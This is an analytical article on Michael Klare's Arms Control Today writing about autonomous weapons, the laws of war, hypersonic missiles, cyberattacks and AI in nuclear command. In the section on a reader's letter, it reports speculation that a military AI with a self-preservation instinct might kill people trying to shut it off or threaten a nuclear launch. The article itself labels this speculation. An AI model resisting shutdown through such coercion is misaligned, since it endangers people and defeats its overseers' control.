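# Michael Klare's Arms Control Today writing on autonomous weapons and military AI

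## Michael Klare, his magazine and the debate he joined in 2018

Michael T. Klare is an American scholar of war and peace. Since 2018 he has written about autonomous weapons and the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), often in the magazine Arms Control Today. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Klare worries that the United States, China and Russia are fielding such weapons, and the software that goes with them, before they understand how the technology behaves in war. He thinks this endangers civilians and makes nuclear war more likely.

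Klare turned to autonomous weapons and military AI at the end of a long academic career. From 1985 to 2018 he was the Five College Professor of Peace and World Security Studies, a post shared by Amherst, Hampshire, Mount Holyoke and Smith colleges and the University of Massachusetts, Amherst. The Forum on the Arms Trade's profile *Michael Klare* also lists him as defense correspondent of The Nation, an American political magazine. He still writes for the magazine, and its author page *Michael T. Klare* (2010, since updated) lists articles up to June 2026, including "AI Goes to War" from March of that year. Several of his earlier books, such as *Resource Wars* and *Blood and Oil*, deal with the struggle for oil and other raw materials. His articles on weapons draw mainly on the military's own strategies, budget requests and speeches, and he relies on other researchers for the technical claims.

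### The Association and its magazine

Arms Control Today is the magazine of the Arms Control Association and appears ten times a year. The Association, a nonprofit membership organization in Washington, dates from 1971 and exists to promote "public understanding and support for effective arms control policies" (Arms Control Today, 2017), so a reader should expect the magazine's writers to favor limits on weapons. The December 2017 masthead lists Klare as secretary of the Association's board, so he was helping to govern the organization before he began this body of work. The magazine prints a notice that opinions in it belong to the authors and not to the Association.

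Klare is also a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association. According to its page *Michael Klare*, the fellowship covers "emerging technologies" and how arms control could reduce the harm they do. On its page *Emerging Technology*, the Association uses that term for technical developments that could transform warfare in unpredictable and possibly hazardous ways. In the preface to *Assessing the Dangers* (2023), a report that collects and updates his main articles, Klare grants that the new weapons may bring military benefits. He says Congress and the press have heard plenty about those, so he aims to redress the balance by appraising the likely downsides.

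Klare writes both features and news reports for the magazine, and the features are better evidence of his own views. The contents page of Arms Control Today (2018) for October lists "Features" and "News & Analysis" separately. In his features, Klare argues a case. He ends *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (2019), the feature where he first treated these weapons at length, by telling diplomats and policymakers that they "must seize this moment" to weigh a total ban and other measures. In his news reports, he mostly describes what governments and campaigners have done and said, and the opinions are theirs. An Arms Control Association listing summarizes one such report from 2023 by stating that the international debate over AI and autonomous weapons "is dividing into two camps."

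### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

The definition at the head of this section follows the wording of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which Klare adopts. He adds a list of the parts that such a weapon needs:

- a mobile platform, such as a drone aircraft, a ship or a ground vehicle
- sensors that scan the surroundings
- processors that classify what the sensors pick up
- algorithms that direct the platform to attack when an allowable target appears

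In 2019 few weapons in service had all of this. Klare's examples fall at different points between an ordinary gun and a machine that fights by itself. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends US warships at close range, can fire automatically when planes or missiles attack the ship. It cannot go out and search for targets, and human operators are always present to take over. Many air-launched missiles can strike a plane or tank after a person has picked it out, but they cannot circle over an area looking for their own targets. The Israeli Harpy drone can loiter over an area for several hours, search for enemy radars and destroy those it finds. People still choose the area and the kind of target before launch, but nobody approves each radar it hits.

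Klare concludes that autonomy is "a matter of degree", and he borrows the Congressional Research Service's idea of a spectrum along which humans grant a system more or less independence for a given task. This is a sensible way to describe the hardware, but it makes it hard to define which weapons count as autonomous. Read literally, the Pentagon's definition seems to include the Phalanx, since the gun, once switched on, can pick out an incoming missile and fire at it. Klare's description excludes the Phalanx because it refers to a mobile platform that searches for targets. Anyone who wants to ban autonomous weapon systems has to choose between the two definitions, because many navies would refuse to give up guns like the Phalanx. Klare tightened his description in the 2023 version, which specifies that the weapon attacks only "under certain conditions" and within a prescribed area, both set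 by its software.

Military writers describe the human role by asking who is "in the loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a person in the loop, the weapon does not attack until that person decides it should. People move out of the loop as machines take over more of the cycle. Some arrangements fall in between, as when a ship's crew can stop an automatic weapon but do not have to approve each shot. Officials sometimes cite the fact that a person launches the weapon as proof of human control, but Klare does not accept this as enough. If a commander releases a drone with orders to attack any adult male carrying a gun, a human is involved, but no human has ordered the killing of the particular man who dies.

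### The rules in 2018

American policy at the time rested on a Pentagon directive of November 2012. It required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The directive did not specify what level was appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that attacked without human approval could therefore comply if the Pentagon decided that its commanders had exercised enough judgment beforehand.

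Officials nonetheless spoke of keeping a "man in the loop", and Klare doubted that they would honor that promise under competitive pressure. He could cite the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts wrote in 2018 that the US military might well feel compelled to build fully autonomous weapons if an enemy fielded systems that made a human in the loop impractical. This forecast about incentives does not show that the Pentagon had already decided to remove people. Klare does not say that it had, but he claims that the weapons then in development and testing would allow less and less human control.

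International talks on autonomous weapons took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its members can add protocols for new kinds of weapons, as they did in 1995 to ban blinding lasers and in 1996 to restrict mines and booby traps. They had set up a group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, which met in Geneva in August 2018. About two dozen states wanted a protocol banning fully autonomous weapons, with support from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental groups. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few members can block what the others want. By March 2019, Klare reported, a handful of states with advanced robotic programs, notably Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, had blocked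 consideration of a ban.

The Geneva talks dealt mostly with civilians and the laws of war. Klare wanted to add nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network of sensors, links and command posts that warns a government of nuclear attack and carries its orders to launch. Klare notes that the major powers also use some of these links to command conventional forces, so an attack on conventional command systems can look like an attack on nuclear ones, and vice versa.

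### The review of *Army of None*

Klare's first piece on autonomous weapons for the magazine in this period was a review of Paul Scharre's *Army of None: Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (2018). Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, was then running the technology program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He had also worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense under Presidents Bush and Obama and played a leading role in setting its policy on unmanned and autonomous systems, according to the author's note in Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022).

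Klare's review of *Army of None* (2018), in the November issue, is almost entirely admiring. He begins with Scharre's test, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can complete the whole cycle of searching for a target, deciding to attack and attacking. Besides the Harpy, he describes Aegis, the combination of radars, computers and missiles that protects US warships. In a mode called "auto-special", Aegis launches missiles at whatever it has identified as a hostile plane or missile, and the crew can intervene only to abort.

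Klare then explains why armed forces want more autonomy. Robots can be smaller and faster than crewed vehicles, they do not tire, and commanders can send them on missions that would be suicidal for people. Civilian firms had already developed the necessary image recognition for self-driving cars. Pentagon planners also expected any war with China or Russia to involve more planes, missiles and ships than human operators could track. Another reason was fear of rivals. Scharre observed that the main rationale for full autonomy seemed to be the assumption that others might build it, and he warned that this could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Klare allows that reports of Chinese and Russian progress may be exaggerated, but argues that even exaggerated reports are enough to support the Pentagon's case for going faster.

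The passage that struck Klare most comes from Scharre's own military service. Scharre and some fellow soldiers were on a ridge on the Afghan-Pakistani border when a girl of perhaps five or six came by, herding goats. They could hear her talking on a radio and believed she was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. Scharre says the rules of war made her an enemy combatant, so they could have shot her, but none of them considered it. He very much doubts that anyone could train a machine to make that distinction, and Klare repeats the doubt with approval. If Scharre has the law right, a robot that followed it perfectly might have shot her, so the story bears on more than whether robots can obey the law.

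Campaigners for a ban held that machines would never be able to tell civilians from combatants. Scharre thought it possible in theory to build machines that complied with the law, but considered the risk of misjudgment too great to let them work without human supervision. Klare reported both positions in the review without choosing between them, and returned to the subject four months later.

Klare goes furthest beyond summarizing Scharre's book when he discusses nuclear weapons. He remarks that most of the book is about conventional battlefields, where the chief fear is a robot that behaves like a rogue soldier. He picks out two dangers that matter more for arms control. One is that governments, pressed for time in a crisis, will give machines more control over launching nuclear missiles. Scharre objects that a machine cannot grasp the consequences of its actions and has "no ability to step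 back from the brink of war."

The other danger is to second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons meant to survive a first attack and retaliate. Submarines and mobile missile launchers have been safe because an enemy could not follow them all in real time. Drones with good enough image recognition might change that. Klare argues that even unreliable drones could do harm, because a government that believed its submarines were exposed might launch early in a crisis rather than lose them. Its opponent, expecting this, might strike even earlier. His example is Sea Hunter, a crewless US Navy prototype built to track submarines. In 2018 this scenario was hypothetical, with no actual case to support it. The least certain step was the first, that drones could find submarines reliably or that leaders would believe they could.

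Much of what Klare wrote over the next two years draws on this review. His March 2019 feature opens with Sea Hunter and cites Scharre's book for the details of Aegis and the Harpy. He also took from Scharre the idea of humans as a "fail-safe" against catastrophe and the complaint that policymakers had neglected the risk of escalation.

### The "Arms Control Tomorrow" series

The month after the review, Klare began a series of features called "Arms Control Tomorrow". Daryl Kimball, the Association's executive director and the magazine's publisher, had the idea for it. Klare was also writing for a wider public. His article *Alexa, Send Nukes* (2018), on AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons, came out that December on the website TomDispatch and in The Nation.

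The magazine has not been consistent about the length of the series. In a note under the March 2019 feature, it called the piece the second installment, but in a note under *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020), in which Klare set out his proposals, it referred to a "four-part" series from 2019 and 2020. Klare resolves the discrepancy in the preface to the 2023 report, where he gives the issue in which each chapter first appeared. The series has five parts, but the first appeared in December 2018, so a count limited to 2019 and 2020 misses it. The strategy article, published in December 2020, is a sequel.

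| Issue | Article | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | *The Challenges of Emerging Technologies* | Overview of the new technologies and the dispute over their military use |
| March 2019 | *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* | Whether such weapons can be lawful, and how to control them |
| June 2019 | *An "Arms Race in Speed"* | Hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound |
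| November 2019 | *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?* | Cyberattacks that reach NC3 |
| April 2020 | *"Skynet" Revisited* | Automation of military and nuclear command |
| December 2020 (sequel) | *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* | A plan for limits, from expert meetings to treaties |

The Association later reused the series title for *Arms Control Tomorrow* (2023), a report by Shannon Bugos, one of its policy analysts. The report is based on five expert workshops that the Association ran in 2021 and 2022 and is not a collection of Klare's articles.

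## 2019: whether autonomous weapons can obey the laws of war

In his March 2019 feature, "Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War", Klare returns to a question he left open in his review of Scharre's book, whether a machine that picks its own targets could obey the laws of war. He doubts it, at least where fighters mix with civilians. He begins with another worry, that the machines will go wrong.

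Much of the technology is new, and nobody has tried it in real combat. Klare compares an armed robot to a self-driving car. Engineers can test the car under controlled conditions with a person supervising, but those tests don't reproduce a busy highway. If they add armor and a gun and send it into battle, no amount of training will prepare its software for everything it meets. He cites Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, who wrote in 2018 that nobody can confidently calculate or control how new military technologies will interact. Klare grants that any new weapon brings a risk of accidents, but with an autonomous weapon there may also be no one watching who could stop it.

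Klare's only experimental evidence concerns image classifiers, software that sorts images into categories. In a 2017 experiment, Anish Athalye and colleagues made a model turtle with a surface designed to deceive a classifier, which repeatedly identified it as a rifle. Klare presents this as software failing when an object differs slightly from its standard picture, but the experiment does not show how often the software of 2017 would have misidentified an ordinary turtle or an ordinary farmer. It is better evidence for his next point, that an enemy could trick such systems.

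### The pickup truck and the sniper

The first legal duty Klare discusses is distinction. Armed forces must tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may attack only military targets. His account agrees with Article 48 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty usually called Additional Protocol I. The United States has not joined the treaty, but according to *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), most of the treaty's rules on attacks are also customary law, which binds states that have not joined it. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher taught law at the US Naval War College and wrote the article to oppose a ban on autonomous weapons.

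In a large tank battle, Klare says, it may be fairly easy to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. But in many recent wars, fighters have armed ordinary pickup trucks and covered them with tarpaulins. He thinks a hardened veteran might spot the difference and a robot probably would not. He gives no evidence for this, and the truck may be a poor example, because a machine with good sensors could be better than a soldier with binoculars at finding out what is under the tarpaulin. Schmitt and Thurnher describe aircraft that can watch a target for long periods, with sensors that can identify an object's material, listen to it and intercept its communications.

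The soldier may have the advantage in working out what the people in the truck intend. Klare quotes *Making the Case* (2016), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, on the human ability to identify with other people. The report argues that telling a fighter from a civilian often depends on tone of voice, facial expressions or body language.

Klare leaves out the Protocol's rule for doubtful cases. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, and there is a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. So a robot that cannot tell what is under the tarpaulin can still obey the law by not shooting. It is harder to decide how much doubt should prevent an attack. Schmitt and Thurnher say that doubt rules out an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate.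 They imagine software that uses sensor readings to estimate the probability that a target is lawful. A figure small enough to be a child would lower the probability, and someone firing a weapon would raise it. The robot would hold its fire whenever there was too much doubt. They admit that this would be very hard to program. They also suggest that a robot could wait until the other side fired first, since it has no life to protect. That would protect civilians, but a commander who kept losing robots to disguised trucks would be tempted to let them fire first.

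Klare misstates the second duty, proportionality. He says it requires armed forces to use no more force than they need to achieve their objective, while sparing civilians unnecessary harm. The Protocol instead forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack that uses the least force needed can therefore still be illegal, if the expected harm to civilians is too great for the military gain. Klare's wording is closer to a separate duty, in Article 57, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), incidental harm to civilians is lawful only if the attacker both took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

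The difference between Klare's version of the rule and the treaty's matters in his other example, a sniper firing from an inhabited tenement. Under Klare's version, a robot would have to find the smallest weapon that would stop the sniper, a problem engineers might solve. Under the treaty, it would also have to decide whether stopping the sniper was worth the residents' lives.

Schmitt and Thurnher think software could do part of this. American forces already have a procedure for estimating civilian casualties from a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. The military gain is harder to estimate because it depends on the state of the battle. A sniper who has pinned down a platoon matters more than one covering a street that nobody needs to cross. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that machines are unlikely to make such judgments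 robustly on their own any time soon. Stating the rule correctly would therefore have strengthened Klare's argument, since the rule depends on a judgment that even these opponents of a ban did not expect machines to make soon.

They answer that people can make the judgment earlier. Before launch, a commander could set how many civilian deaths the weapon may risk for each kind of target. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that risking one civilian death to destroy an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Human Rights Watch objects that proportionality depends on conditions at the time of the attack, which nobody can fully foresee at launch. Schmitt and Thurnher accept part of this, saying that relying on the limits generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last set them. On that view, using an automatic gun that fires seconds after a sailor switches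 it on is much easier to justify than using a drone that has been circling a city for two days.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Klare says that as long as people control weapons, they can in theory be held accountable for violations. He asks who would be accountable when a machine decides to kill, but does not answer. Human Rights Watch argues that in most cases nobody would be. A crime requires a guilty mind, which a machine does not have. A commander who neither ordered the attack nor could have foreseen it would not be guilty either. Superiors can be liable for crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but that doctrine covers crimes by subordinates, not malfunctions. Victims could hardly sue instead, because American law protects the government, and usually its weapons contractors, from such claims.

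Schmitt and Thurnher reply that somebody programs the weapon and somebody decides to launch it, and both can commit war crimes. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into a place where the two mix commits the crime of indiscriminate attack, and a commander who ordered it is guilty too. This seems right, and it probably covers Klare's example of a drone sent to attack any adult male with a gun, since civilians in many countries carry guns. Their argument does not cover cases where everyone took reasonable care and the machine still did something nobody could have predicted. This gap already exists, because ordinary missiles also go astray without anyone committing a crime, but it would grow if armies handed more decisions to machines.

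### The case that existing law is enough

Klare gives the opponents of a ban one argument, that the weapons can become intelligent enough to comply with the law. Schmitt and Thurnher have a better one, which applies even to unintelligent weapons. They distinguish weapons that are illegal in themselves from legal weapons used illegally. An inaccurate weapon is illegal in itself only if its user could never direct it at lawful targets. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, a robot that cannot recognize civilians may lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. A robot designed for use in cities would be illegal if it could not tell civilians from combatants. It would also be illegal to use an autonomous weapon where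 another readily available system would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians.

This contradicts Klare less than it seems to, because both of his cases involve fighting among civilians and he concedes the point for a tank battle. The practical disagreement is about whether armies would use such weapons only in the desert. Human Rights Watch doubts they would, because defenders of cluster munitions made the same argument, and armies then fired these weapons into populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

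Schmitt and Thurnher also question the standard that critics apply to machines. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, believing that it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close enough to see two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, but mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. The law requires people to act reasonably, and Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason to demand more of machines. If machines made fewer such mistakes than people, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

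The US government made a similar case in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020), a State Department paper by Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state. Ford argues that whether machines can make correct decisions is an empirical question that tests could answer. He thinks that in many circumstances, the judgment people exercise while developing and deploying a weapon may matter more than their control over it at a given moment. The United States already reviews weapons for compliance with the laws of war before deploying them, and Ford knows of no persuasive evidence that such reviews cannot deal with autonomous weapons.

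Even Schmitt and Thurnher, who are on Ford's side, say that a legal review does not normally consider proportionality, because that depends on the circumstances of each attack. Ford says American reviews do look at a weapon's intended setting and rules of engagement, which helps, but no review can settle in advance whether to fire at a particular sniper in a particular building. His call for testing is reasonable, but he reports no test results, and tests on a range would be open to Klare's objection about the self-driving car.

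In 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher also called a ban premature, since no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage. That argument is much weaker now. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, describes such weapons as rapidly approaching operational use, although defensive systems are still the most common kind. The newer weapons may not be able to meet the legal duties, and there is less time left to find out before commanders start relying on them.

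### Three strategies for control

The most far-reaching of the three strategies that Klare compares is a new CCW protocol banning the development, deployment or use of fully autonomous weapons. Supporters say that only a ban can prevent violations of the laws of war, and that it would also make unintended escalation less likely. Opponents claim that the weapons will learn to comply, and the CCW's consensus rule is another obstacle. Klare reports these arguments without taking a side. *Arms Control Today* had already published a fuller case for a ban, *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, by the political scientist Frank Sauer (2016). Sauer argues that a verifiable ban is the best solution while nobody has the weapons, because it would prevent an arms race and benefit everyone. He admits that the 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a limited precedent, since autonomy is more valuable to armed forces than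 those lasers were.

France and Germany proposed the second strategy, a political declaration that people must keep control over weapons, together with a nonbinding code of conduct. Under the code, states would be accountable for misdeeds committed with autonomous weapons, someone would always be able to disable a weapon that malfunctioned, and governments would test new systems openly before deploying them. Klare writes that the code could "require" these things, but a government could ignore it without breaking any law. Supporters thought the proposal was the best that could be achieved. Campaigners for a ban replied that it would not stop the arms race and would let some states field dangerous and unpredictable weapons.

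The third strategy appeals to ethics. It holds that only people have the moral capacity to justify taking a human life, so no one may hand that decision to a machine. Its legal basis is the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who introduced it into the Hague Convention of 1899. In cases no treaty covers, the clause protects civilians and combatants under established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

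Klare misquotes the last phrase as "human conscience". The Protocol says "public conscience", as does the 1899 text that *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (2010) reproduces. The slip does some harm because "human conscience" suggests that the clause requires a human being to make the decision, which would rule out autonomous weapons. "Public conscience" means what people in general find acceptable, and campaigners have to produce evidence of that. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries, in which 56 percent opposed developing and using the weapons, and a 2013 American survey, in which 68 percent of those with an opinion were against them. But 56 percent is weak support for a rule meant to bind every government. The ethical argument can still rely on the "principles of humanity", which Klare quotes correctly.

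A more serious problem is that the Martens Clause applies only where treaties do not. Schmitt and Thurnher regard it as a failsafe for gaps in the law and think few gaps remain. Human Rights Watch answers that existing treaties cover autonomous weapons only in general terms, and that the clause helped bring about the ban on blinding lasers. The ICRC says the clause at least ensures that people affected by war never lose all protection merely because no treaty covers their case. The Lieber Institute's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series* notes an enduring debate over how to interpret it. Because its scope and meaning are disputed, the clause is more useful as an argument for negotiating a ban than as a substitute for one.

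Klare does not choose among the three options. He puts the ban first, and it is the only one he names in his closing appeal, but there he asks diplomats only to consider it.

Klare also left out some options. The next month, the magazine printed two letters about his article in *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2019). In one, Lisa Bergstrom, a technology and security specialist, added two options, a binding CCW protocol that stopped short of a ban and a ban negotiated outside the CCW, like the 1997 treaty on land mines. She preferred the limited protocol, which might require that a human operator always be available to take over. She thought a total ban would be better, but the states with the most advanced programs would have to agree to it, and they were very skeptical of any control.

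Cook takes a similar middle position in *Taming Killer Robots*, accepting that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful but proposing a legal requirement of "meaningful human control". In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer argued for a binding duty of the same kind, which he called difficult but feasible. Such a requirement suits the legal evidence better than any of Klare's three strategies, because it would address the case of the sniper in the tenement without banning autonomous weapons from a tank battle in the desert. Governments would still have to agree on what "meaningful" meant.

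### Checking that states comply

Klare does not discuss how anyone would verify a ban. Inspectors can count missiles, but Sauer points out that full autonomy may eventually depend on a software switch. Inspectors would then struggle to tell whether a particular drone was operating autonomously at a given moment. Michael Horowitz, of the University of Pennsylvania, told The Economist that limits on autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques", as reported in Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*.

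Ford considers having an international authority examine the source code of every weapon system, but calls this entirely unworkable. He doubts that governments would hand over the code for their most advanced weapons, or that the authority could keep it safe. A state could also change the software after passing inspection, or have a second computer send the order to fire. Without verification, he argues, a ban would bind scrupulous governments and leave Russia and China free to cheat. He acknowledges that the United States abides by the treaty against biological weapons, which has no verification system, but adds that Russia and Syria have used chemical weapons despite a treaty that has one.

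This is a strong objection to relying on a ban for military security, but a weaker reason to prefer the alternatives. A code of conduct, or a rule requiring that an operator be able to take over, would be just as hard to check. Ford wants states to keep the laws of war, even though no inspectors examine a commander's reasoning before each attack.

### A reader's complaint about AI in command

Jonathan Rodriguez, who had founded a company that made computerized glasses, wrote the other letter in *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons*. He complained that Klare had overlooked the enormous risks of using AI in command. Programs could already beat the best human poker players, he wrote, so governments would be tempted to let similar systems decide when to escalate a war. Two such systems could misread each other and escalate almost instantly. A machine might also bluff recklessly because it had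 nothing to lose. Rodriguez contrasted it with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer and father of two who disbelieved a computer warning of an American nuclear attack in 1983. Giving the machine an instinct for self-preservation could be worse, he thought, since it might kill anyone who tried to switch it off, or threaten to launch nuclear weapons.

The last steps are speculation, and Rodriguez does not explain why a government would give a weapon such an instinct. But the complaint is a fair criticism of the March article, in which Klare mentions escalation mainly as a result of drone swarms threatening missile submarines and does not discuss machines in command. He had touched on that danger in his review of Scharre, and he returned to it at length in April 2020.

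## 2019–2020: how faster warfare could lead to nuclear war, and Klare's plan to prevent it

In December 2020, in the sequel to his series, Klare described four routes to nuclear war: machines in command, drone swarms, hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks. He fears that a conventional war could turn nuclear by mistake. He does not expect any government to choose a nuclear exchange, since all of them know what the consequences would be. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries all plan to strike the enemy's radars, missile batteries and command posts as soon as fighting begins, and he thinks new technology will make those attacks faster and harder to interpret.

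Some of those command posts also serve nuclear forces. James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this "entanglement". Suppose a country bombs a communications center to hamper its enemy's air force, and the center also carries warnings of nuclear attack. The enemy's leaders then have to work out whether a nuclear strike is coming, and they may decide to launch while they still can. Acton thinks that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, both sides could have strong incentives to attack such shared systems, because doing so would disrupt the enemy's conventional operations. Klare uses entanglement to explain every route to nuclear war he describes except the one through AI in command.

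### Drone swarms

By December 2020, Klare had named surface ships, air-defense radars and command centers as targets for swarms, in addition to the missile submarines he had worried about since 2018. A raid on a shared command center could therefore cause the misreading that Acton describes.

The danger to submarines still depends on a technical advance. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls AI tracking of submarines and mobile launchers especially destabilizing. He describes it as a scenario, though, and does not say that anyone can do it reliably. Attacks on fixed sites don't require that advance. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure with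 autonomous weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. If he is right, governments are willing to take this risk. But Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so a country under such an attack does not always assume the worst.

### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. A glide vehicle rides a rocket to the edge of space, separates, and glides without power along the top of the atmosphere. A hypersonic cruise missile has its own engine and stays in the atmosphere. Klare (2019) reported in *An 'Arms Race in Speed'* that the United States mainly wanted hypersonic weapons with conventional warheads for regional wars, while Russia was about to put a nuclear-armed glider, the Avangard, on some of its intercontinental missiles.

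Klare sees two ways for a defender to misread an attack. "Warhead ambiguity" means the defender cannot tell whether an incoming missile is nuclear and, with no time to find out, may assume it is. Congress refused to fund gliders launched on intercontinental missiles because of this risk. "Target ambiguity" can arise even when the defender knows the warheads are conventional. If the missiles are heading for radars or command centers that also serve its nuclear forces, the defender may think a nuclear attack will follow.

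To show how little time there would be, Klare says that a glide vehicle could cover 2,000 miles in five minutes. This is wrong, because it would require a speed of 24,000 miles an hour, more than 30 times the speed of sound. The trip takes about 31 minutes at Mach 5 and about 8 at Mach 20, and most of these weapons are slower than Mach 20. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* puts the top speed of the fastest gliders near Mach 18 and calculates that air resistance would halve that speed over 6,000 kilometers.

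Five minutes is possible over shorter distances, since a missile at Mach 5 covers a little over 300 miles in that time. Two countries with launchers that close together could have very little warning. Klare's April 2020 article reasonably applies the five-minute figure to missiles with ranges upward of 500 kilometers, or about 310 miles. The correction also doesn't remove his two kinds of ambiguity, since a defender with ten minutes would still not know what kind of warhead the missile carried.

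The correction weakens the claim that hypersonic weapons have changed the situation even more. Ballistic missiles have flown at hypersonic speeds for more than half a century. The Union of Concerned Scientists finds that a glider arrives later than a ballistic warhead launched on the same rocket, because the glider spends most of its flight pushing through air. Existing satellites can also detect it. The group based its model on test data from an American glider, and defense officials reply that classified data show better performance.

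The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, also sees a limited use for hypersonic weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Faces Wins, Losses With Hypersonic Weapons*, they would suit only strikes that had to land within 15 to 30 minutes on targets with defenses that can stop ballistic missiles in mid-flight. Cheaper missiles would do for other targets. The CBO's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* estimates that 300 hypersonic missiles would cost $17.9 billion to buy and maintain for 20 years, compared with $13.4 billion for ballistic missiles with maneuverable warheads.

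These findings support Klare's advice that Congress ask what the weapons were for before paying for them. They give less support to his other proposals, which were a moratorium on flight tests, limits on numbers, and exchanges of information to help countries tell conventional missiles from nuclear ones. A ballistic or cruise missile that hits a shared command center creates the same target ambiguity as a hypersonic one, so a treaty that covered only hypersonic weapons would leave much of the danger in place.

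### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

A cyberattack can reach the same command systems without a missile. NC3 depends on computers at every step, from spotting a launch to sending the president's order. In *Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes?*, Klare (2019) argues that nobody can make such a network completely safe, because it mixes equipment and software of different ages, an enemy can tamper with parts during manufacture or delivery, and much of it relies on the public electricity grid.

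Klare's most dangerous case is a cyberattack early in a crisis that cripples shared command systems. The victim, expecting missiles to follow, might fire first. He quotes James Miller and Richard Fontaine, who thought that NATO and Russia would both have "overwhelming incentives to go early" with cyberattacks in a European war. Leaders who suspected that an enemy had hidden malicious software in their warning system might also stop trusting the system and launch out of fear, even before anyone activated the software. It is doubtful that distrust would lead to a launch, since leaders who distrust their warning system also have a reason to ignore an alarm. Klare's remaining scenarios are an exchange of attacks on power grids and banks that escalates, and a third party that fakes a missile warning.

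American policy made these scenarios more worrying. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018 treated a cyberattack on NC3 as possible grounds for a nuclear response. That September, a new presidential memorandum, still secret, let commanders carry out some cyberattacks without asking the White House each time. The American strategy of "defending forward" includes planting software in foreign networks for later use. Officials described the strategy as defensive, but Klare expected rivals to see it as preparation for attack.

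Klare has better evidence of hacking in general than of hacking nuclear command systems. He cites American sabotage of Iranian centrifuges and North Korean missile tests, and Russian software in the American power grid. For nuclear command systems, he says only that the major powers are "believed" to have planted such software, though the secrecy of the subject perhaps makes better evidence impossible to get. He wanted the United States, Russia and China to agree not to plant it there.

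### "'Skynet' Revisited"

*‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, April 2020) takes its title from the computer that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, though Klare says at the outset that the Pentagon was planning no such system. The Pentagon had requested $7 billion to modernize nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), the largest item in a $28.9 billion request for nuclear modernization. Neither the budget papers nor the Nuclear Posture Review listed more automation as a goal. Klare inferred it from the planned technology, particularly decision-support systems. He expected people to keep the final say over a launch while machines assessed the enemy's actions and narrowed the possible responses.

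Klare gives a fair account of the reasons for wanting to use AI. More satellites, radars and aircraft were sending commanders more data than they could read, and faster missiles and cyberattacks were leaving them less time to read it. AI might pick out what mattered, tell false alarms from real ones and offer the president a list of responses.

He also found that the Pentagon meant to connect its nuclear command system (NC3) to a new network for conventional war, called Joint All-Domain Command and Control. The network was to gather data from sensors everywhere, condense it and send it to all the forces in a battle. General John Hyten, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that this network and NC3 were "intertwined", although some nuclear parts would have to stay separate. Klare concluded that data from a conventional battle would flow automatically into nuclear warning systems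 and might raise the level of alert. In these remarks, Hyten confirmed the connection but did not say which data would cross it or whether a person would check it first.

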